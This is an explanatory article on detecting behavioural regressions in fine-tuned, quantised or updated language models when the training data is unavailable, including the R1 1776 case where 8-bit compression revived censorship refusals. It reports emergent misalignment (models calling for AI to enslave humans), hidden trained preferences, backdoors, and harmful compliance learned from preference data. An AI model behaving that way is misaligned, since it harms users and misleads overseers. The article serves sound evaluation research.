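# Testing for behavioural regressions in a modified model when the original training data is unavailable

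## Comparing a changed model with its original when the training data is missing

A large language model turns input into text using billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets these weights by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then on smaller sets of examples that show how an assistant should answer. Many developers publish the weights but not the training data or their internal tests. Other people then modify the model. They may train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), edit facts in it, make it forget a topic (unlearning), or store its weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run (quantisation).

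Each of these changes can damage something that nobody meant to touch. If the person making the change had the developer's data and tests, they could rerun everything to see what broke. Without them, they can usually only compare the model from before the change with the one from after. Here, the *original model* is the model before the change under test (many papers call it the base model), and the *modified model* is the model after it.

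A *regression* is an unintended loss of a behaviour or ability that the original model had. The term comes from software engineering, where it means that something that worked in the last version fails in the new one. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language tasks. If a bank fine-tunes a model to stop giving tax advice, it has removed that ability on purpose, so the loss is not a regression. The weights don't record that purpose, so someone has to supply it.

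### Why software tests do not carry over

Programmers catch regressions with unit tests, which run one piece of code on a fixed input and compare the result with the known correct one. Xie and colleagues considered this infeasible for large neural networks because nobody can split such a network into functions and test each one.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes real changes harder to detect. Models usually choose each word partly by chance, but the same weights can give different answers even at temperature zero, the setting that turns this chance off. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, attribute this to rounding. Computer arithmetic gives slightly different sums depending on the order of addition, and results vary with the hardware, the serving software and the batch of requests processed together.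 A prompt that a model answered correctly yesterday and wrongly today is therefore very weak evidence that the model has changed. For this reason, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, begins with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ.

There is also no specification that lists the right answer to every prompt a model may receive, so testers have to use the original model's answers as the reference. Those answers may be wrong, so a difference between the two models counts as a regression only after someone judges that the original's answer was better.

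Testing only the behaviour that a modification targeted can miss regressions elsewhere. A change to one function in a well-built program mostly leaves the others alone, but a model's weights are shared across everything it does, and changing them, as Kaplan notes, can alter behaviour anywhere. For instance, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Another example is *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. The modified model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also produced statements that AI should enslave humans, and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions, its answers were misaligned 20% of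 the time, against 0% for the original, and with GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50%. Models that the team trained on secure code did not behave like this, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching.

Later work found that the effect is real but very uneven. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that induce it and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. Their score shows how far fine-tuning moved a model from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible result (1). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Ministral's score may be inflated because the model also lost nearly 7 points of general ability, which can look like misbehaviour, and Qwen's may be low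 because the fine-tuning method had little effect on its unusual architecture. A more worrying result for testers is that the insecure-code data, averaged over the models, produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues first used, but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Some prompts are more likely than others to reveal a regression. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 chat prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text. The modified model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts nearer to that data, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Prompts close to the fine-tuning task therefore deserve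 a larger share of the tests, but not all of them, because a correlation of that size leaves plenty of bad answers further out. Measuring the distance also requires the fine-tuning prompts, so someone who lacks them can only guess which test prompts are near.

### Who holds the data and who holds the weights

What a tester can do depends on what the tester has, and the common cases differ a good deal.

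A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own correspondence has the original weights, the modified weights and its own examples. It lacks only the developer's data, so it can still make any comparison between the two models. It can send both the same *prompt bank* (a fixed set of prompts) and compare the answers, or compare the probabilities that each model assigns to those answers. It can record activations in both, or subtract one set of weights from the other. It can also repeat its fine-tune with half the examples, or with a different random seed, and see whether the same regressions appear. However, it cannot check the modified model against what the developer originally taught without guessing what that was.

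An outside auditor with both sets of weights and neither dataset can still make all the direct comparisons, but cannot run controlled retraining experiments and has to write the prompts. This limits some methods more than others. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that methods based on activations find only what the chosen prompts bring out. When they mixed 313 examples of a hidden behaviour into their prompts, a standard statistical technique separated those examples from the rest, but it failed with 10. They instead subtract the original's weight matrices from the modified model's and extract the directions in which the difference is largest, which requires no training data. The auditor then has to run text through the model to see what activates each direction, but ordinary text will do. An auditor who can reach the models only through a provider's interface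 can compare only the models' answers, not their activations or weights.

Comparison is hardest when the original model is no longer available. Providers update models under unchanged names, and a modifier may overwrite the only copy. Published benchmark scores for the original may survive, but an average from somebody else's test setup does not show which items the original got right. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the modified weights alone, without the original weights to subtract, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. An auditor has no obvious way to know in advance how well it will work on a given model. Saved answers from the original would be much more useful. If somebody ran it on a large prompt bank and kept the output, most of the statistics below still work on those prompts, but not on others. Saving the output takes little effort,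 but it can only be done while the original is still available.

### What the training data would provide

The most obvious loss is a held-out set, data that the developer keeps out of training and uses for testing. It comes from the same distribution as the training data, so a drop in the model's score on it directly measures how much of the original training a modification has undone. Testers can use public benchmarks instead, but these have a different mix of subjects and formats, so a model can keep its benchmark scores while getting worse on the requests its users send.

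Without the training data, a researcher also cannot retrain a control. To show that a particular ingredient caused a change, a researcher trains a second model in the same way but without that ingredient. Domingues and colleagues did this for twelve of their thirteen datasets, keeping the prompts, settings and random seed the same but replacing the bad answers with well-behaved ones. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which indicates that the content of the answers caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself. The auditor could not run this kind of control, although the hospital could run one on its own fine-tune.

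The ability to trace a behaviour to the examples behind it is the hardest thing to replace when the training data is missing. Research on the Olmo models, which have open data, illustrates its value. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes these models with their training data, training recipes and intermediate versions. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used this material to find out why one stage of training weakened Olmo's refusals. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) presented the research in June, and Ai2 described it on 9 September 2026. The paper examined preference training, a late stage in which the model sees pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better. Training on Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs, raised general test scores but also made models readier to comply with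 harmful requests.

In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire passed both answers of each pair through a model and recorded which internal features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) were stronger in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They grouped features that tend to occur together and used the differences to predict how training would shift the model's own answers. In their main experiments, on Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual shifts. The same analysis pointed to the pairs responsible. In many of these, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The requests were often framed as fiction; one asks a rogue AI in an invented world without ethics to find a dealer. Changing the training objective to counter this signal restored much of the model's tendency to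 refuse and kept most of the gain in general ability.

An auditor with only the two checkpoints would have seen refusals fall. That fall is ambiguous, because Bhalla and colleagues found that the model also refused fewer harmless requests, which is presumably an improvement. The training data made it possible to identify the examples that caused the damage.

Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a harmful behaviour in the older OLMo 2 7B to its preference-training data. After that training, the model had begun to obey harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers took 150 prompts that the checkpoint before preference training refused and the one after it obeyed, and averaged the difference in activations between the two responses. They then computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected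 answers in each of 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that average. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead, so that the model was trained to prefer the refusal, cut them by 78% but slightly reduced its mathematics performance. Someone with both checkpoints but no training data could still find the direction in which the model had moved, but the later steps require the training pairs.

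Refusal may be an unusually easy target, though. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes similar attempts on the open Olmo 3 data, at an earlier stage of training. Many broad behaviours came back even when the model saw only narrow slices of the data, such as coding examples. Refusal was the main exception. The post's best guess is that no small set of examples teaches the other behaviours, and that almost any training shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that includes them. If that is right, an auditor without the data loses less than the Goodfire results suggest, at least for behaviours that could not be traced to particular examples even with the data.

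Finally, the training data shows what the developer trained in, including behaviours no one would think to check. Dolci contains a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish around them. The preferred answers write the scene and the rejected ones decline, and after training the model readily complied with such requests. Flattery is another example. Scores on general flattery tests barely changed, but Goodfire found that the model had begun to praise users who sent it nonsensical physics. A later modification could remove equally obscure behaviours, some of them useful, and a tester who had never seen the data would have no reason to write a prompt that reveals the loss.

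### Counting losses and gains on the same items

If the original model or its answers are still available, the basic method is a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same items and the tester compares the answers item by item. Suppose the original gets 800 of 1,000 items right and the modified model gets 820.

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model right** | 740 | 60 |
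| **Original model wrong** | 80 | 120 |

The modified model gets 60 items wrong that the original gets right. Each of these is a *negative flip*. A summary table would still show an improvement, because the net gain is 20 items, or 2 percentage points.

Papers calculate the rate of such flips with two different denominators, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated. Xie and colleagues divide by all items, which gives 60/1,000, or 6%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the original got right, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%. These rates are close because the original got most items right. If it had got only 400 right and lost the same 60, the rates would be 6% and 15%. Dividing by all items makes regressions look rarer when the original is weak, because it had few correct answers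 to lose. Sheng and Lu's rate is closer to what an existing user wants to know.

Is the 2-point gain real? Kübler and colleagues recommend a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the modification had made no difference to accuracy, then each item on which the two models disagree would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. Items on which they agree carry no information about this and drop out. With *b* losses and *c* gains the statistic is

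(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 80)² / 140 ≈ 2.86.

Under the coin-toss assumption, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value of 2.86 or more occurs about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gain could be luck.

Ignoring the pairing makes the test much less sensitive. A tester who treated 800 and 820 as scores from two unrelated samples would get a p of about 0.25 from the same data. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for typical compressed models, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, enough to mistake real damage for noise. With pairing, they could attribute a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama-3.1 8B to the compression (p below 0.0001). They prefer a one-sided version of the test, which computes the exact probability that a fair coin would give at least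 as many losses. For 60 losses out of 140, that probability is about 0.96, so there is no sign that the modified model is worse overall.

The changed model still got 60 items wrong that the original had answered correctly. McNemar's test measures the balance between losses and gains, not how many there are. The statistic would be zero if there were 60 of each. With no losses and 20 gains, it would be 20, though the net improvement would be the same 2 points as in the example. Anyone who depends on particular old answers therefore needs the flip rate as well as the test result.

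The flip rate has its own weakness, because answers can flip even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that relied on it. Xie and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, twice on a paraphrase task, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 86.03% both times, but 4.17% of the items went from right to wrong. A single version of a model can also give different answers to the same item without retraining. Kaplan cites measurements on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which this happened 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. In the worked example, the two models' answers differ on 14% of items. Testers should run the original twice on the same 1,000 items before calling the 60 losses damage.

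### When the modified model fails no test at all

Safety tests often end with a reported failure rate of zero, for example when the modified model handles all 300 test prompts properly.

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that it passes all of 300 independent prompts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Zero failures in 300 prompts therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of prompts. Ruling out a rate of 0.1%, which is a thousand failures a day for a model that answers a million prompts daily, takes about 3,000 test prompts.

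The calculation assumes independent prompts, but test sets often break that assumption by asking the same question in several wordings. Two of Kaplan's test sets each contain 180 prompts, made from 30 questions worded six ways. He counts the 30 questions as the independent units because answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated. Zero failures in 180 independent prompts would put the limit at 1.7%. If the six paraphrases always passed or failed together, the true limit would be about 9.5%.

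The bound also holds only for prompts from the population the tester sampled. Testing on three hundred English medical questions gives no bound for questions in Korean, or for a *backdoor*, a behaviour trained to appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The bound is also limited to the settings used in the test, such as whether reasoning is on. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before answering, on medical advice of which a growing share was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights drifted steadily as the share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a clean result from the default setting then gives no bound for the model they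 run.

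## R1 1776, a censorship fix that failed after compression

A clean test result can also depend on numerical precision. In February 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. It passed Perplexity's censorship test almost perfectly and kept its scores in mathematics and general knowledge. But Perplexity had tested the model at full precision and ran a compressed copy for its customers, and outside researchers found that compression had brought back many of DeepSeek-R1's refusals.

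### Fine-tuning without DeepSeek's data

DeepSeek published R1's weights but not the examples that had trained it to refuse, so Perplexity had to infer what those examples probably covered. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the procedure. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are sensitive in China. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to identify 40,000 prompts about these topics and discarded any that contained personal information. It then paired each prompt with a factual answer that included step-by-step reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Good answers were hard to find, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, and the company did not disclose where it got them.

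Two models are called R1 1776. The procedure described above produced the larger one, which has 671 billion weights. Perplexity also released a version with 70 billion weights. Its model page, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, lists the original model as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of the full R1, a process called distillation. The audit described below tested the 70B model, so its results are not direct evidence about the larger one.

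For the censorship test, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page for the 671B model, describes a multilingual set of over 1,000 examples. Human annotators and model judges assessed how likely a model was to evade each question or give a sanitised answer. DeepSeek-R1 censored about 85% of them and R1 1776 none. Perplexity published these scores for the 70B model:

| Test | Original 70B model | R1 1776 70B |
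|---|---|---|
| Censorship of China-related topics | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.2 | 65.05 |

If the censorship score is a percentage, 0.2 means about two answers in a thousand. No other score changed by more than 0.3 points. The published weights are in bf16, a 16-bit number format that developers commonly treat as full precision.

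### A search for refused topics

A fixed test set covers only the topics its creators thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list, without access to a model's training data, everything the model refuses to discuss. Their program works like a web crawler, which follows the links on one page to find the next.

The crawl begins with a single generic topic. The program gets the model to list subjects that the model may avoid, and keeps the first ten. It discards any that mean the same as one already found, using a similarity score that the researchers calibrated on 154 hand-labelled pairs. For each new topic, the model writes six requests for help, which the program sends back to it as ordinary prompts. If the model refuses at least half, the topic counts as refused and joins the pool from which the program draws its next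 starting point. At the end, another language model clusters the refused topics.

The separate test is needed because a model may list topics that it would discuss if asked. The test also has to use realistic requests. An early version inserted each topic into a stock question, which worked for subjects like fraud but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as refusals to answer questions about the model's personal preferences.

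To find out how much the crawl misses, the researchers ran it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. According to the abstract, it found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the recall of 0.83 in the text. Asking the model directly what it refuses found 28 topics, a recall of 0.77, and took fewer prompts. On this evidence, the crawl has little advantage over direct questions. It did much better than them on the 70B DeepSeek model, where it found politically sensitive topics that they had not revealed. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full list of topics for that model, so the crawl's recall there is unknown.

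The method can find a refusal only if the model can generate a description of the topic. It also requires some control over how the model's answer begins, which most commercial interfaces do not allow.

### Refusals at 8 bits but not at 16

The results table lists twelve clusters of topics that are politically sensitive in China. The 70B DeepSeek model refused all twelve. The 8-bit version of R1 1776 answered on two, protests and subversive content, and refused the other ten, including Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and sensitive historical events. The 16-bit version refused none of those ten.

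The 8-bit refusals also resembled DeepSeek's own. When the DeepSeek model refuses, it usually ends its reasoning immediately and gives a stock apology, as it did in 96% of the refusals in a balanced sample of 300 responses. Rager and colleagues show the 8-bit R1 1776 doing the same on a question about the Tiananmen Square protests, while the 16-bit version reasons about the question and answers it. This looks like a specific trained behaviour returning rather than a general increase in caution. Perplexity's fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the old refusals without removing them.

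The paper's introduction claims more broadly that the crawl found many political refusals in R1 1776 that Perplexity's fixed test set had missed, and it doesn't mention precision. The abstract calls the model robust to censorship and attributes the refusals to the quantised version. The results table confirms this, because its column for R1 1776 is marked as 8-bit. Perplexity's test set therefore seems to have given the right result for the version Perplexity tested. The choice of prompts probably didn't hide the regression, since Tiananmen and Taiwan are obvious topics for a censorship test, but Perplexity needed to run the prompts on the quantised version as well.

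The crawl reports clusters rather than a rate, so it does not show how often the 8-bit model refused. It counts a topic as answered when the model refuses two requests out of six, so "none" for the 16-bit version doesn't mean that it never refused. Still, the ordinary instability of single answers would produce far fewer than ten clusters changing in the same direction.

### Perplexity's response

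Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's public interface. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the interface was running the quantised version, which censored substantially more than the version the company had evaluated during development. The problem was fixed as of 8 April 2025. The paper's account appears to be the only public record of Perplexity's response. It omits what Perplexity changed and whether the interface was serving the 70B or the 671B model.

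Later evidence is consistent with the fix having worked. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1's censorship, sent 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored to R1 1776 through the same interface and found no refusals.

The study also found a possible drawback of the fine-tuning. On 600 of these prompts, it compared R1 1776's answers with answers that the researchers got from DeepSeek-R1 by bypassing its refusals. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 preferred DeepSeek-R1's in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%, margins too large to be chance. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. Whether this is a regression is debatable, because DeepSeek-R1 would normally have refused these questions, so its users weren't getting correct answers before. But the results suggest that the model's knowledge of these subjects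 became less reliable, which neither a censorship score nor a mathematics benchmark would reveal.

### Why rounding might undo a fine-tune

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values (some formats space them unevenly). With *N* bits there are about 2^*N* values, so the gap between them is

Δ = (*w*_max − *w*_min) / 2^*N*,

where *w*_max and *w*_min are the largest and smallest weights in the group being rounded. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the gap 16 times wider.

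Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight by a small amount δ. If δ is less than the rounding step Δ, the old and new values may round to the same number, which erases the change. The chance of this is 1 − δ/Δ for a weight at a random position between two rounding boundaries. *QUAIL* (2026) uses this argument to explain why models that have "unlearned" some material can recover it when quantised. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) adds that 8-bit steps are often fine enough to preserve such changes, while 4-bit steps tend to mask them.

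Some weights do cross a rounding boundary, so rounding would not necessarily remove Perplexity's correction from R1 1776 and leave DeepSeek's refusals behind. If the gap between rounded values is 0.01 and fine-tuning moved every weight by 0.001, nine weights in ten stay put and the tenth moves by 0.01, so the average movement is still 0.001. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) makes this point formally. When small changes are spread over enough weights, their combined effect can survive even coarse rounding, but it does not survive when the changes all fall inside a single interval near zero.

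In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) subtracted an original model's weights from a fine-tuned model's, before and after quantising both. Two 4-bit methods preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning change along its original direction. Rounding is much finer at 8 bits, so lost updates are a weak explanation for a failure at that precision. The crawl cannot show why a model refuses, so the cause of R1 1776's regression remains unknown.

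### The pattern of the errors

Masud and Shefa's main experiment shows that behaviour can change a great deal after compression even when the fine-tuning survives. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas by training it on number sequences written by a copy that had been told to prefer pandas. Asked for its favourite animal, the 16-bit model gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, against 17% for controls trained on neutral sequences. Quantising to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, one quantisation method raised the probability to 64% and another cut it to 29%. The gap over the controls was about 1.3 times its 16-bit size with the first method and 0.3 times with the second, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by less than 4%.

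The researchers then shuffled the first method's errors among neighbouring weights, which kept the sizes of the errors the same. Depending on the shuffle, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength. In models trained on text that openly praised pandas, the preference stayed within 4% of its original strength under both 4-bit methods. This result makes R1 1776's failure harder to explain, since Perplexity also trained its model on explicit answers.

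Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found similar behaviour in the refusals of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya first measured the effect of 8-bit rounding as a baseline. The rounding changed the wording of most answers. A model judge changed its verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, and none of the overall rates changed significantly.

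At 4 bits, two of the models shifted in opposite directions. In a test designed to make refusal harder, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 prompts changing for the worse and 33 for the better. Based on Kaya's own hand labels, the rise was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B became more restrictive. On 400 prompts written to get past a model's refusals, its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop was not simply an improvement.

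To test whether those particular rounding errors caused the change, or whether any disturbance of the same size would have, Kaya added shuffled errors and random noise of equal size to the 16-bit weights. Across six of these versions of each model, the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors gave estimates in the opposite direction, and doubling the errors made both shifts larger. A version of Llama with errors half the normal size already complied 5.8 points less often, but the probabilities it assigned to ordinary text had barely changed, so a quality check based on those probabilities would probably have passed it.

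Ordinary quality scores can miss much larger changes. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine, text quality held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5. Seven of the nine were 4-bit versions made with the popular methods AWQ and GPTQ, and the other two used 3 and 2 bits.

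None of the nine was an 8-bit version. In all three studies, 8-bit models behaved much like their originals on average, and Kaya recommends 8 bits to anyone with enough memory. That seems right as general advice, but R1 1776 is a clear exception. The models in these studies had at most about 7 billion weights, and none had been fine-tuned to reverse a behaviour that an earlier developer had deliberately trained in. Either difference from R1 1776 might matter, but no experiment has separated the two.

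### Testing the version that will run

A test result applies only to the exact weights and number format tested. The number of bits alone doesn't identify the format. Kaya found that a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp shifted neither Qwen nor Llama, while another format with the same average number of bits per weight shifted Qwen.

Operators can round more than a model's weights. While a model writes, it caches intermediate results for the preceding text, and storing these at lower precision saves memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate of Mixtral-8x7B barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.4%, but the model complied with 19 of the 120 requests it had previously refused. The percentages imply that about 22 others went from compliance to refusal. Some of this is the usual instability, since even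 an 8-bit cache turned 12 refusals into compliance.

The right check for R1 1776 would have taken little extra work. Perplexity already had the 1,000 examples and the judges, so it could have run the examples on the 8-bit copy and compared each answer with the 16-bit model's. The comparison has to cover both increases and decreases in refusals. Kadadekar's screen, like many safety tests, flags models that refuse less, but R1 1776's regression was that it refused more.

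The same gap exists for anyone who downloads the model. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, lists 18 quantised versions on the page for Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, but the censorship score of 0.2 on that page is for the 16-bit weights.

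## New versions of open models that lose old correct answers

A new version of a model can score higher on average and still produce negative flips, which are wrong answers to questions the old version got right. Sheng and Lu counted these flips in real releases and tested whether any signal available when the model answers could predict them. Testers often can't subtract the old version's weights from the new version's. For example, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B have layers of different widths.

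### How many answers the updates lost

The study covers five updates between models with 7 to 9 billion weights, all dating from between December 2023 and April 2025: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. Sheng and Lu tested the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, which has school word problems, and the harder MATH), and two programming benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP), which check code with unit tests. Each model answered each question once at temperature zero, with Qwen3's reasoning mode off. The researchers excluded answers that hit the length limit.

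Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro, which fell by 0.6 points. In total, though, the updates lost 3,082 of the original models' 19,836 correct answers, or about 16%.

| Benchmark | Originally correct, five updates | Lost | Lowest and highest loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,901 | 1,367 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA | 672 | 260 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
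| GSM8K | 4,534 | 325 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | 8,185 | 923 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | 436 | 71 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | 1,108 | 136 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

The highest rate was Mistral's on MATH, where the new version lost 248 of 449 correct answers while its accuracy rose by 1.8 points. In one of the GSM8K losses, a dance teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, and the model has to calculate her weekly income. Qwen2.5 counted 33 classes and correctly answered $7,425. Qwen3 misread the question as one class per weekday, counted 13 in total, and answered $2,925, which would be correct for that number of classes.

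The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the damage, because a model that guesses gets some items right by luck and may well miss them next time. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects its counts for the changes that random guessing would produce. On GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%, Qwen2.5 got 147 of 448 questions right, or 33%. If it guessed evenly whenever it didn't know, it knew about 47 answers and guessed about 100 correctly. Fresh guesses on those 100 questions would miss about 75. Qwen3 missed only 61 of the 147, so luck could account for every loss. Luck is a poor explanation for losses in mathematics and code, where a guess is rarely right.

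Some of the losses may also be ordinary instability, since the study has no repeat run of the original.

### Earlier attempts to prevent flips

The measure came from image classification, and Xie and colleagues applied it to language tasks. When they replaced BERT with a larger version on a task of spotting duplicate questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of answers changed from right to wrong.

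Two remedies reduced flips from right to wrong answers. The first was distillation, training the new model to match the old one's probabilities on the items the new model would otherwise flip. It cut flips by 31% on average when only the random seed had changed, and by 36% when the new model was larger. The second was a majority vote among five newly trained models, which cut flips by 56% when only the seed had changed and by 21% when the new models were larger. The vote doesn't use the old model, so its success with only a new seed suggests that many of those flips came from random variation between training runs, which averaging several runs removes.

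Both studies of flips described so far depend on an answer being right or wrong, which doesn't suit a summary. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a project at Apple, extends the measure to generated text. The researchers score each model's output against a reference text and count a negative flip whenever the new score is lower. When they moved a summarisation system from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score rose slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Two equally good models would give about the same figure, because any drop counts, however small. The researchers also report the average size of the drops, which is more informative.

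MUSCLE addresses a common situation in industry. A company adapts an open model to a task by training an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. When a new version of the model comes out, the company has to train the adapter again. MUSCLE adds a further round of training on the same task data. If the model being trained already predicts the next word correctly, this round keeps its probabilities close to those of the newly adapted model; otherwise, it moves them towards those of the old adapted model.

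On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, MUSCLE reduced the flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% of items to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, so part of the reduction may come from having a better model. The method does little when the old model is much weaker. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, and preserving its behaviour in the move to Phi 1.5 lowered accuracy by 3 points and prevented almost no flips. MUSCLE also doesn't work when the vocabulary changes, as it did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

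Someone without the developer's data can still measure the flip rate, because it requires only the task data. The flip rate is also still used to limit what training may damage. For example, *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets the threshold at which a model declines to answer according to how many originally correct answers would be lost.

### Signals that might predict a flip

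MUSCLE is meant to prevent flips. Sheng and Lu instead looked for a warning sign on each request, so that an operator could send doubtful requests to a person or to the old model. The four main signals they tested all require access to the models' probabilities or activations.

*Confidence* is calculated from one model's probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the most likely option. For a longer answer, it is the average log-probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) that the model writes.

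*Likelihood drift* compares the two models on a fixed text, such as an answer written by the modified model. Each model computes the probability of every token in the answer, and the drift is the modified model's average log-probability minus the original's. A large positive value means that the modified model assigns the answer's tokens much higher probabilities on average than the original does. The same calculation works on an answer written by the original model.

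*KL divergence* compares the whole set of probabilities rather than only those of the tokens in the answer. For an original distribution *p* and a modified distribution *q* it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *x*. It is zero if the two are identical. If the original gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the modified model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 log(1.8) + 0.1 log(0.2) ≈ 0.37, with natural logarithms. Swapping the models gives 0.51, so the direction matters. For longer answers, Sheng and Lu computed the divergence at each token and averaged it. To save work they used only the 50 likeliest tokens at each step, which held more than 99.9% of the probability on average.

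*Representation drift* is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' last-layer activations. The two layers must have the same width, which is true for only three of the five updates.

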